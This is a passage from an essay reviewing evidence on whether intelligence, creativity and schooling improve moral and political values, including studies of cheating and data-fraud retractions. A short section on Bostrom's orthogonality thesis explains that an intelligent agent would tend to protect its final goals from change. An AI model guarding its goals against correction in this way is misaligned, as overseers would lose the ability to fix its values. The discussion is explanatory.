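Here "copies" is the number of copies a person has of that version (0, 1 or 2), and the weight reflects how strongly that version correlates with test performance. The score predicts ability only roughly, but it is useful because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each stretch of DNA a child inherits. Fraternal twins raised in the same home therefore differ in their scores randomly, much as if an experimenter had tossed a coin.

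Rafael Ahlskog applied this to Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*. The twin with the higher score tended to be less socially conservative on matters such as immigration and criminal justice, whether the family was rich or poor. On economic policy, a higher score moved people from poorer families to the left, toward more redistribution, and people from richer families to the right, so the average effect was close to zero.

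Ahlskog's explanation is that cognitive ability helps people work out which policies suit their class. The bright child of a cleaner and the bright child of a factory owner each see more clearly how higher taxes would affect families like their own, so their views end up further apart. The economic results therefore seem to reflect better judgment about one's own interests more than agreement on what is fair.

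A random difference in DNA is good evidence of a cause, but the cause may not be intelligence. The same genetic variants could also affect temperament, such as curiosity, and change attitudes that way.

The family studies suggest that intelligence has a modest causal effect on social attitudes. If half of the −.20 correlation between intelligence and right-wing attitudes is causal, raising someone's IQ by 15 points would lower their score on those attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little for people who know them to notice.

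### Moral truth, educated opinion or weaker intuitions

One interpretation is that intelligence helps people see moral truths. If moral questions have right answers, as many philosophers believe, better reasoners should make fewer mistakes about them, as they do in arithmetic. Abler people are less authoritarian, which fits this interpretation if one already thinks authoritarianism is a mistake. But better reasoners should also converge, and the Swedish twins moved apart on economic policy. It is also unclear what moral truth would lead abler British adults to value care and equality less.

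A defender of the view that smarter minds hold better values could say that the differences in ability between people are too small to test it. On a quantum mechanics quiz, people with an IQ of 115 might do little better than those with an IQ of 100, because almost nobody can work out the subject unaided. Moral truth could be just as difficult. If so, the existing correlations cannot support the view either.

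Alternatively, more intelligent people may pick up the opinions of the educated people around them. They are more likely to go to university and to work with other graduates, and they may be quicker to learn which views their classmates and colleagues respect. This would explain why more intelligent Americans look down on conservative groups in particular. It also fits a study of 2,769 young people from Minnesota in which intelligence had no link with social attitudes at 17 (Petrova, 2026, *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*). It is also compatible with the Swedish results for social attitudes, because the twin with the higher score may have stayed in school longer.

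On this view, the link should reverse wherever educated opinion is illiberal. Early in the twentieth century, for example, many leading British and American scientists supported eugenics, and an able student may have been more likely than a farmhand to be taught that the state should sterilize the "unfit". The main difficulty for this view is again the British finding on care and equality, because educated people in Britain generally say they value both.

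The third possibility is that reasoning weakens moral intuitions of every kind. Someone who asks why purity matters may find no good answer and stop caring about it, then do the same with loyalty and even equality. Zakharin and Bates favor this explanation, which predicted their results. But if cognitive ability weakened all intuitions, it should also weaken the feeling that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and Bostyn and colleagues found no sign of that. The Australians' greater concern for benevolence does not fit this explanation well either.

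Of the three explanations, educated opinion probably explains the most about prejudice and social attitudes, though none explains all the results. If educated opinion is the main explanation, the correlations are weak evidence of what people would value if they became more intelligent without joining a particular social circle.

### The orthogonality thesis

People in debates about AI often cite the orthogonality thesis against the idea that greater intelligence brings better values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore excel at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on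 a particular beach.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom replies that even if some moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. A philosopher could call such an agent irrational, but it would still be good at getting what it wanted, which is what matters for predicting its behavior.

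Correlations between intelligence and values among people cannot settle whether the thesis is true. Bostrom pictures all possible minds as a vast space in which human minds form a small, tight cluster, with similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. Even if every intelligent person who ever lived had been kind, the reason might be something peculiar to human brains or upbringing, and an intelligent, indifferent machine would still be possible. A correlation of zero among people would not prove the thesis either, because it would not cover minds far more intelligent than any person.

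Evidence about humans is more relevant to proposals like Yudkowsky's, which start from actual people and imagine them improved. Bostrom notes that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some of that person's motives even after being made superintelligent, though he warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt them. He also argues that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, since those goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still has them later. A cruel person who became much more intelligent might therefore become better at preserving their cruel goals, unless they already wanted to become more compassionate.

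### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Many people seem to assume that intelligence and morality go together, in machines as well as in people. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In several of them, participants read about a man or an AI that started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, the man by taking a pill and the AI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants rated how moral each one was before and after the change.

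In the later experiments, Myers and Everett separated moral competence (knowing the norms and predicting harm) from moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those were. A more intelligent agent can reasonably be expected to have more moral competence, but participants also expected it to have better motives. This effect was larger for the machine, whose rated motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, compared with .56 for Tom. Participants also trusted the more intelligent AI much more, while their trust in Tom barely changed.

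In the last experiment, participants expected the gain in intelligence to make Tom and the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Today's more capable AI models tend to match human moral judgments better. Myers and Everett attribute this mostly to developers' deliberate work in training and testing the models. A capable model that has not had this training, or that was retrained to remove its effects, does not show the same alignment.

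## How intelligence and creativity can serve self-justification

Clever people can use their intelligence to find excuses. Psychologists call this rationalization, which means building reasons for a conclusion or act already chosen on other grounds. If clever people often do this, a person who came to think faster might keep the same values and just get better at defending them.

The evidence that creativity or intelligence makes people cheat more is weak. The best-known experiments come from two researchers who have had other papers retracted over suspect data, and later studies by other researchers have conflicting results. There is better evidence that intelligence does little to stop people from arguing only for their own side.

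### How rationalization works

A man filling in his tax return could claim some private car trips as business travel. He wants the money but also wants to think of himself as honest, so he looks for a reason that would let him have both. He might tell himself that he took a work call on one of the trips, or that the tax office has overcharged him in other years. Unless one of these reasons convinces him, he has to give up either the money or his good opinion of himself.

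A person who justifies his own behavior needs an excuse that seems reasonable to him, which limits what he can get away with. Francesca Gino, then at Harvard, and Dan Ariely of Duke University used this idea to explain why most people in experiments cheat a little, but less than they could. Gino and Ariely (2012), in *The Dark Side of Creativity*, also describe an experiment that other researchers published in 1979, in which people chose between two rooms where they could watch a film, one of which had a disabled person sitting in it. When both rooms showed the same film, people tended to choose the room with the disabled person. When the films differed, most people chose the other room, since they could tell themselves that they preferred its film.

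An inventive person should find a usable excuse more often. Suppose that each excuse has a 20% chance of satisfying the person who thinks of it, whatever happened with the others. The chance that at least one of n excuses succeeds is then

1 − (1 − .2)ⁿ

which is 36% for someone who thinks of two and 74% for someone who thinks of six. But a good reasoner may also be harder to satisfy. If each excuse had only a 5% chance, six of them would succeed just 26% of the time. So the theory alone can't tell us whether abler people excuse themselves more.

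### The claim that creative people cheat more

Gino and Ariely tested the idea in five experiments. In the first, 97 students filled in questionnaires about their creativity, choosing adjectives that described them and reporting how often they had done things like painting an original picture. They also took two short intelligence tests, one with ten vocabulary questions and one with three trick questions. In one of the trick questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

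A week later the students did three tasks on which they could cheat:

- They judged which side of a square had more dots, earning 5 cents whenever they answered "right" and half a cent whenever they answered "left", whether or not they were correct.
- They searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10, then reported their own scores after putting their worksheets in a recycling box. The researchers could secretly match the worksheets to the reports.
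- They took a general knowledge quiz and copied their answers onto a sheet where the correct ones were already faintly marked, supposedly by mistake.

Students who were one standard deviation more creative cheated about half a standard deviation more (.51). The figure for intelligence was .06, too small to distinguish from zero. Gino and Ariely expected creativity to matter because it helps people produce original ideas and reinterpret what they already know, both of which help in making excuses. They measured intelligence to check that it was not the real cause.

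This was a weak test of whether intelligence is linked to cheating. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about −.11 to .24, so more intelligent students might have cheated slightly less than others or noticeably more. A thirteen-question test also measures intelligence with a good deal of error, which tends to make real links harder to detect.

In the second experiment, 111 students rearranged jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, many of the sentences contained words such as "original" and "inventive", meant to put them in a creative frame of mind. These students overstated their scores on the number grids by 2.7 on average, compared with 1.1 for the others. Cheating was also more common among them, at 49% compared with 27%.

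The third experiment tested whether excuses were the reason. People rolled a die in private and earned a dollar for each point they reported. Some rolled only once, while others rolled several more times, supposedly to check the die, but had to report the first roll. The extra rolls provided an excuse to lie, because someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can feel that the 5 was nearly the result. If creativity works by supplying excuses, it should matter less to people who already have one. As expected, the creative words clearly raised the reported numbers only among people who rolled once. The fourth experiment measured people's own creativity instead of prompting it, and its link with reported rolls was .56 among people who rolled once and .27 among those who rolled again.

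The design is clever, but none of the experiments recorded the excuses people made. The crucial result in the third experiment also had a p-value of .046, just under the usual threshold of .05, and results that close to the threshold often fail to replicate.

### Retractions and data disputes

In 2014 Gino and Scott Wiltermuth reported the reverse effect, that cheating makes people more creative. *Psychological Science* retracted their paper in 2023. *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, sets out the evidence against one of the paper's experiments. In that experiment, 178 people did a virtual coin toss on which they could cheat, then listed uses for a newspaper. The cheaters listed 8.3 uses on average and the others 6.5.

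The rows of the data file were sorted by whether people had cheated and then by how many uses they listed, except for 13 cheaters whose numbers were out of order. For example, a row with 13 uses was between a row with 4 and a row with 5. The bloggers concluded that someone had changed the out-of-order numbers after sorting the file. When they replaced each one with a number that fitted its position, the difference between cheaters and non-cheaters was no longer statistically significant. They added that, to the best of their knowledge, Gino's coauthors had not helped collect the data.

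The paper was one of four by Gino that Data Colada challenged that year, and all four were retracted. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations, calling them "false and unfounded" in an affidavit quoted in *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026). She sued Harvard, but in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she has asked the judge to reconsider one claim and that Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending.

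Ariely has had two papers retracted. One was a 2012 paper on dishonesty, written with Gino and others. The other was a well-known 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination, which *Psychological Science* retracted in September 2026 after a failed replication and evidence of data tampering. In Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), he accepts that "these data cannot be trusted" and says he is not sure how it happened. Ariely writes on his website that he cannot answer the questions people have raised from his surviving records or his memory. The book *Inside an Academic Scandal* notes that both he and Gino maintain their innocence.

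Four of Gino's papers were retracted after the Harvard investigation. *The Dark Side of Creativity* was not one of them, but it took its number grids, and much of the theory that people cheat only as far as they can while still feeling honest, from a 2008 paper by Ariely and two colleagues. In 2024 the journal that published it issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about whether the 2008 paper's results could be replicated. This doesn't prove that the creativity experiments are wrong, but we should believe their results only to the extent that other researchers find the same thing.

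### Later tests of creativity and cheating

In *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment with 450 people and published their plan in advance. Participants thought of a number from 1 to 8, wrote it down and saw a random number on the screen. If they said the two matched, they earned an extra 50 pence, and nobody could check. Some participants then spent about ten minutes thinking of unusual uses for a pen and a bottle, some looked for a word that linked three others, and some sorted labels by a fixed rule. Then everyone played the number game again.

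Honest players would match 12.5% of the time. By the paper's statistical model, about 27% of players claimed a match in the first game and 48% in the second. If everyone with a real match reported it, roughly a sixth of the remaining players lied in the first game and two fifths in the second. But cheating rose by about the same amount in all three groups, so creative thinking did not seem to be the cause. A separate test of verbal creativity did not predict cheating either.

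This study is the better test because its groups were about three times as large as those in the 2012 experiments, but it is not decisive because it used different tasks to encourage creativity. Reis and colleagues also point out that some tasks may have been more tiring than others, and that mental strain can make people more honest.

*Are Creative People More Unethical?* (Zettler, 2021) may explain why creativity made no difference. It describes two studies of about 1,000 people each by the psychologist Ingo Zettler and his colleagues. In one, people imagined situations such as getting too much change in a shop, and gave reasons both for keeping the money and for returning it. The more creative people thought of more and better reasons, and their advantage was the same for both. Creativity would therefore help someone argue that the shop can afford the loss, but also that the cashier might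 have to make it up.

In the other study, the result depended on how the researchers measured creativity. People who described themselves as creative cheated slightly more on one task, while people who did well on creativity tests cheated slightly less. A second cheating task showed no consistent link. This is a problem for Gino and Ariely's first experiment, which relied entirely on self-descriptions, because people who exaggerate their originality may also exaggerate their scores.

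Other researchers have linked creativity to dishonesty. *Creative Liars*, by Beaussart, Andrews and Kaufman, reports that more creative people had less integrity. In *The Gray Side of Creativity* (2015), Mai, Ellis and Welsh found that creative people were more dishonest only if they had first been prompted to think creatively. Reis and colleagues looked for the same pattern but did not find it.

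*Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) combined 36 studies and found that more creative people tended to be more unethical. PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* reports that the link did not depend on how researchers had measured creativity, or on people's age, sex or social class. The analysis is the best evidence that some link exists, but it appeared before the 2023 retractions and could not test whether excuses explain the link, because too few studies had examined that question.

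Even if creativity does make people cheat more, intelligence would have only a small effect on cheating through creativity. Reis and colleagues cite a correlation of only .25 between intelligence and the ability to think of many different ideas. If creativity had the full effect that Gino and Ariely reported, an extra 15 IQ points would raise cheating in this way by about .13 of a standard deviation (.25 × .51). The true figure is probably much smaller.

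### Ability can also favor honesty

Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol tested intelligence more directly in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017). They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon. Honest reports should average 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests reported lower numbers on average, which suggests that they lied less. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern among 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

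Cautious lying could explain some of this pattern. A bright soldier who rolls a 1 might report a 4 because too many sixes would look suspicious, and he would then look more honest than a comrade who claimed a 6. Still, the study had many more participants than Gino and Ariely's first experiment and much more at stake than a few dollars, and it gives no support to the idea that smarter people cheat more.

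Thinking harder may also affect honest and dishonest people differently. Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem (2020) scanned people's brains while they looked for three differences in each pair of pictures. Participants earned money whenever they said they had found all three, but some pairs had fewer, so claiming the money for those meant lying. Brain areas associated with cognitive control (overriding a habit or impulse) were more active in people who usually cheated when they told the truth, and in people who were usually honest when they cheated.

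Speer and colleagues concluded that people need self-control to act against their moral default. Habitual cheats need it to resist the money, and honest people need it to overcome their reluctance to lie. If they are right, more self-control would not make everyone behave better. But these brain areas are active during many kinds of mental effort, so the scans cannot show exactly what people were doing, including whether the honest people were making up excuses.

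### Arguing for one's own side

People can justify beliefs the same way they justify actions. Someone who wants to keep believing something looks for reasons to believe it, and stops looking once there seem to be enough.

In the 1980s the psychologist David Perkins asked people about public questions, such as whether a deposit on bottles and cans would reduce litter, and counted their arguments on each side. People with higher IQs gave more arguments for their own view, but hardly any more for the other side. Most of them lacked the habit of looking for opposing arguments, but they seem to have been capable of finding them, because in later work people produced many more when an interviewer pressed them.

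Keith Stanovich and Richard West call this tendency myside bias, meaning that people judge evidence and arguments in a way that favors what they already think or want. In one experiment, they told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. When it was a German car on American roads, about 78% of the students thought the United States should ban it. When it was an American car on German roads, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test that correlates strongly with general intelligence, were about as biased as the rest.

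More intelligent people may also be worse at noticing their own biases. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. Most thought they were less biased than others, an error known as the bias blind spot, and this tendency was slightly stronger in people with higher cognitive ability. Those people had no advantage on the tested biases that would justify their belief. One plausible explanation is that people who have usually been right in school assume they are right about themselves too.

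So greater intelligence does not seem to make people argue more fairly, but that doesn't mean it makes them argue less fairly. The best-known evidence that it does has not held up well.

### Motivated numeracy

The stronger claim comes mainly from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues. They tested how good 1,111 American adults were with numbers, then showed them a table of results. Some people saw results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

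| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better than those who did not. Of the 298 users, 223 got better (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 others (84%). The cream seems to work at a glance because 223 is by far the largest number and many more users got better than got worse. But more people used the cream than did not, so the right comparison is between proportions.

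Other people saw the same numbers, but the rows were now cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the people in each version, which reversed the right answer.

On the skin cream problem, people who were better with numbers got the right answer much more often, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, liberals did better when the right answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it was that the ban increased crime. People who were less good with numbers were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it favored their side than when it favored the other side. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was about 45 points.

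Kahan's explanation is that people with strong numerical skills use them selectively. If a liberal who is good with numbers glances at the table and the ban seems to work, she likes this conclusion and stops there. If the ban seems to fail, she works out the percentages and discovers that it succeeded. Someone who can't work out the percentages is likely to stop at the first impression in both cases, so that person's politics make less difference.

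Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Therese Lind and colleagues gave Swedish adults similar tables about refugees and crime. People misread figures that clashed with their outlook, but those who were better with numbers did so less, the opposite of what Kahan would predict. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication of the original study and did not confirm that more numerate people are more biased. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large sample chosen to represent the American public.

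Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) also question what the original result means. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in what they want to be true. Suppose someone has read several good studies in which gun bans reduced crime. If a new table seems to show the opposite, she can sensibly suspect that she has misread it and check, as she would if a restaurant bill were twice what she expected. She would do this even if she didn't care which party was right, and checking would help her more if she were good with numbers.

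To separate the two explanations, they measured both people's earlier beliefs and their politics in three studies. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but no more among those with greater cognitive ability. Ability did seem to strengthen the influence of earlier beliefs. Kahan could reply that people often adopted those beliefs because their political side held them, in which case the bias would have entered earlier. But on the present evidence, able people are about as politically biased as others.

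The distinction matters for predicting how faster thinking would affect people. If able people mainly use their skill to protect their party, more facts might not help much. But correcting false beliefs could help a great deal if they mainly rely on what they already believe, and proposals like Yudkowsky's would correct those beliefs as well as speed up thinking.

### Flexible excuses and flexible perspectives

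Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change how one thinks about something. In a common test, people sort cards by a rule, such as color, and have to work out the new rule when it changes without warning. Gino and Ariely saw this ability as a danger because it could help people reinterpret their own misconduct. But people also need it to see a quarrel from the other side.

A man who has promised to visit his mother on Sunday but would rather watch football may decide that she sounded tired on the phone and would probably like to rest. Or he may realize that she has been cooking since Saturday and will eat alone if he stays at home. Either way he has to imagine her situation, but in the first case he stops as soon as he finds a version that suits him. He can check his reasoning by asking whether he would accept the same excuse from his brother. This is one reason it may help to look at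 one's own conflicts as an outsider would.

In *The Psychological Roots of Intellectual Humility* (2019), Leor Zmigrod and her colleagues found that people who did better on tests of cognitive flexibility were more intellectually humble, as were more intelligent people. The two abilities seemed to substitute for each other, so people with either one tended to be humble even without the other. This counts against the idea that mental ability mainly makes people better at justifying themselves.

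However, Zmigrod and colleagues measured humility with a questionnaire, and West and colleagues' work on the bias blind spot suggests that able people may overestimate how open-minded they are. Someone can also sincerely agree that they are often wrong and still be certain they are right about who should pay for their mother's care.

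## Whether schooling makes people more tolerant

People with more education tend to be more tolerant of immigrants. D'Hombres and Nunziata (2015), in *Wish You Were Here?*, analyzed surveys that asked nearly 67,000 people in 12 western European countries whether their country should let in many immigrants, some, a few or none. For each additional year of education, people were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to answer "some" or "many". At that rate, someone with 16 years of education would be about 12 points more likely to give one of those answers than someone with 11.

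Schooling may have changed what educated people think, or tolerant and able people may stay in school longer. Educated people may also have learned which answers other educated people approve of, and give those answers whatever they privately believe. Unless schooling changes what people really think, the association between schooling and tolerance doesn't support the idea that someone who knew more would hold better values.

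Most of the research relies on people's views on immigration, which are an imperfect measure of tolerance. Someone who wants fewer immigrants because rents are rising may treat immigrant neighbors well, and an employer who wants more immigrants may only want cheap labor.

### Comparing people on either side of a new law

Governments have created something close to an experiment by raising the school-leaving age. Suppose a country raises it from 15 to 16 for everyone born from January 1958 onward. People born in December 1957 and people born a month later grew up with the same news, the same teachers and similar parents, but only the younger group had to stay in school for the extra year. If attitudes otherwise change gradually from one birth year to the next, a sudden jump at the cutoff probably comes from the law. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

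The law changes schooling for only some of the younger group. Suppose that 60% of pupils already stayed until 16, and that the law raises this to 90%. Decades later, 50% of the older group and 53% of the younger group have a favorable view of immigration. The jump is only 3 points, but it must come from the 30% of pupils whom the law kept in school, since nothing changed for the others. The effect on those pupils is therefore

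3 points ÷ .30 = 10 points

This method is called instrumental variables, and the law is the instrument. It estimates the effect only for the 30%, whom economists call compliers. The effect could be different for pupils who were heading for university and would have stayed anyway, or for the 10% who left early in spite of the law.

The division also magnifies error. If chance could move the 3-point jump up or down by 3 points, the estimate for compliers could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. So a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

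The method also assumes that the law affected attitudes only by keeping people in school, which is not always true. The economist Kjell Salvanes and his coauthors found that people who benefited from one Norwegian school reform, and their parents, later rewarded the Labour Party for delivering it. Someone who used that reform to study how education affects voting would have mistaken this gratitude for an effect of schooling. Gratitude to a party is less likely to distort opinions about immigrants.

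### What happened after the leaving age rose

Cavaille and Marshall (2018), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, studied six such reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. Among people who stayed in school because of the reforms, an extra year of secondary education substantially reduced opposition to immigration later in life. It also made them less likely to think that immigration makes their country a worse place to live, or to feel close to far-right anti-immigration parties.

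West Germany's states raised compulsory schooling from eight years to nine at different times, beginning with Hamburg in 1949 and ending with Bavaria in 1969. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (Margaryan, Paul and Siedler, 2018) uses these differences to compare people of the same age whose states had required different amounts of schooling. In surveys that began in 1999, about 30% of people said they were "very concerned" about immigration. An extra year of schooling lowered the chance of saying so by 6.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The reform also seems to have affected the next generation, as adult children were almost 7 percentage points less likely to be very concerned for each extra year it had kept their mothers in school.

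Better jobs do not seem to explain this, because the extra year had no significant effect on employment or income. It did make people more trusting of others. What the extra year taught may matter too, since it was mostly about citizenship and preparing for work.

D'Hombres and Nunziata found larger effects when they used schooling reforms in the 12 countries they studied. An extra year of schooling raised the chance of wanting to admit some or many immigrants by 8.8 percentage points for immigrants of the same ethnic group as most of the population, 9.7 points for those of other ethnic groups and 10 points for those from poorer countries outside Europe. To check the method, they repeated the analysis with invented reforms at random dates, and the effects disappeared.

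These figures are about four times as large as the 2.5 points in the ordinary comparison. That is surprising, because if tolerant people tend to stay in school longer, correcting for that should have made the figure smaller. D'Hombres and Nunziata suggest that compliers have more room to change, because they tend to end up with few qualifications, which makes them more exposed to whatever harm immigration does and more likely to resent it. Chance may also have inflated the figures, since when a method is imprecise, the estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be the ones that chance has pushed upward.

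Extra schooling seems to have changed people's minds about immigrants without making them care more about others in general. D'Hombres and Nunziata found that it made people more tolerant of diversity and more likely to think that immigration benefits the country, but they found no effect on altruism or on the desire for equality.

Schooling does not always make people more left-wing. In *Education and Voting Conservative*, Marshall (2015) studied a British reform that kept almost half of all pupils in school for at least another year. Each additional year raised their chance of voting Conservative later in life by 12 percentage points.

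### Reforms that changed little

A Norwegian reform added two years of compulsory schooling, twice as much as the German reform. Finseraas, Skorge and Strøm (2018), in *Does education affect immigration attitudes?*, found no significant difference in attitudes to immigration between people educated before and after the Norwegian reform. They suggest that if education has an effect, it probably comes from schooling beyond the basic level.

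Sweden extended compulsory schooling to nine years around the same time as West Germany. Feng (2024), in *Triangulating the Relationship Between Education and Attitudes Toward Immigration*, compared 3,755 people who grew up under the old and new systems and found that their attitudes differed by .025 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from zero. But the reform added only 0.2 to 0.7 years of education on average, so the difference corresponds to .04 to .13 of a standard deviation per full year of schooling. The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, and the estimates changed direction when Feng looked only at people born close to the cutoff. The result is compatible with a modest effect or with none.

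There is less evidence from outside Europe. Urbina (2020), in *What Is the Effect of Schooling on Gender-Egalitarianism?*, compared people schooled before and after reforms in Colombia and Mexico. In preliminary results, an extra year of schooling had little effect on beliefs about equality between men and women, except that people thought education was more valuable for girls. They may have learned that from going to school rather than from what their teachers said about women.

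MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025) reviews the research on immigration and reports mixed findings, with some studies showing a small positive effect and others no clear effect. The Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with the large estimates from the 12-country study, since both mainly concern pupils who would otherwise have left school early. The evidence best fits a real effect that is smaller than 10 points per year of schooling and varies by country.

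None of these studies can rule out that schools only teach people to sound tolerant. D'Hombres and Nunziata reply that the surveys were anonymous, and that it is unclear whether educated people want approval more than others do. They add that even pretending to be tolerant could help people live together. That might be enough for a government, but people who only pretend to be tolerant are still prejudiced.

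There is some evidence that the answers are sincere. Margaryan and colleagues cite a correlation of .40 across German states between the share of people who are very concerned about immigration and the share who vote for far-right parties. People vote in private, so they have no interviewer to please. However, the correlation is based on data for whole states, so it cannot show that people who stayed in school longer also voted differently.

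### Twins with different amounts of schooling

Comparing twins who differ in education, which removes the influence of shared genes and upbringing, usually produces smaller effects. Feng also studied 922 pairs of Swedish identical twins, about half of which differed in years of education. In an ordinary comparison between families, each additional year was associated with attitudes to immigration about .14 of a standard deviation more favorable. Between twins, the difference was .05. Measurement error probably does not explain much of the drop, because Feng took the twins' education from official records.

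Authoritarianism shows a similar pattern. Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, studied 1,264 Norwegian twins, both identical and fraternal. If shared genes explain why educated people are less authoritarian, one twin's education should predict the other's authoritarianism better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. If the home explains it, the prediction should work about equally well in both. On this basis, they attributed 25% of the association to genes and 47% to shared environment. The remaining 28% could come from schooling or from events that affected only one twin.

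About a third of the shared environment's contribution to the link between education and lower authoritarianism came from the social status the twins remembered their families having. The twins' status as adults did not seem to explain the rest of the link, which counts against the theory that educated people are less authoritarian because they feel more secure. The participants were between 55 and 70, and the genetic share of the link was not statistically significant on its own (Petrova, 2026, *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*).

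Twin studies of broader political views have produced conflicting results. Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, in *Educational attainment has a causal effect on economic but not social ideology*, found that education made Danish twins slightly more conservative on economic issues but did not affect their views on social ones. Among Swedish twins, education had no effect on economic views but made people less socially conservative, mainly on immigration and multiculturalism.

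The Danish twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and the Swedish twins between 1943 and 1958, so some of the Swedes were at university during the student protests of the late 1960s and early 1970s. University may have exposed them to radical politics that later students rarely met. The choice of questions also matters, because the effect on the Swedish twins' social views was no longer significant when the questions were chosen to resemble the Danish ones.

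### Why twins and school reforms give different answers

| Effect of one more year of education | Ordinary comparison | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would admit some or many immigrants (reforms, 12 countries) | +2.3 to 2.6 points | +8.8 to 10 points |
| Very concerned about immigration (reform, West Germany) | −4.4 points | −6.3 points |
| Favorable to immigration (identical twins, Sweden) | +.14 to .15 standard deviations | +.05 standard deviations |

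The German figure can be converted to the same units as the Swedish one. If concern about immigration follows a bell curve, reducing the share of very concerned people from 30% to 23.7% means lowering everyone's concern by about .19 of a standard deviation, which is nearly four times the Swedish twin effect.

The gap exists partly because the two methods concern different people. A change in the school leaving age affects pupils who would have left at the first opportunity, whereas twins can differ at any level of education. In about 22% of Feng's pairs, one twin stopped after 12 years of education and the other went further. A ninth year of school may change people more than a fourth year of an engineering degree does. Feng, however, expected higher education to matter more, and the Norwegian reform fits that view better than the German one does.

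A reform also changes a whole age group at once. A pupil who stays for a ninth year is joined by classmates who would also have left, and if they all become a little more tolerant, they may reinforce each other for years afterward. Comparing age groups captures this shared effect more fully than comparing twins. Twins may also influence each other. A woman who comes home from university with new opinions about immigration will probably discuss them with her twin, which makes the two more alike and the effect of her education seem smaller than it was.

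For these reasons the twin estimates may be somewhat too low, while the largest reform estimates are probably too high. Still, the twin studies produce fairly similar results, with about a third of the ordinary association remaining after accounting for family background.

### College and intelligence

Changes in the school leaving age are weak evidence about the effects of college, because few of the pupils they affect go on to it. The best evidence on how college and intelligence interact comes from Joshua Isen and his colleagues, who followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota. In this group, intelligence had no link with social attitudes at 17. The researchers asked them again at 24 and 29 about traditional values, including their views on obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline for children.

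Petrova reports that people who never went to college became slightly more traditional as they grew older, and that their intelligence made no difference to how much they changed. Those who went to college became less traditional, and the more intelligent they were, the more they changed. This pattern was strongest among people who went on to graduate or professional school. Isen and his colleagues found something similar among 3,291 of the participants' parents. Intelligence was strongly linked to less traditional views only among parents who had been to college.

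College seems to have had more effect on the tolerance of brilliant students than on that of average students at the same college. If intelligence mattered only because it gets people into college, both groups should have changed by about the same amount. Among people who didn't go to college, intelligence had almost no effect.

At 17, teenagers who later attended a four-year university were slightly more traditional than those who did not, perhaps because conventional teenagers do what their teachers ask and so get in. This is evidence against the view that college merely attracts people who already hold progressive opinions.

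Margaryan and colleagues, however, describe a Swiss study in which Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin followed adolescents through their education. The more educated were more favorable to immigrants, but individuals' attitudes did not change significantly as they advanced, so much of the difference must have existed beforehand. Attitudes to immigrants may form earlier than attitudes to obscenity or religious authority. Feng suggests that education may instead affect opinions about immigration mainly in middle age, when graduates and non-graduates have lived different lives for decades.

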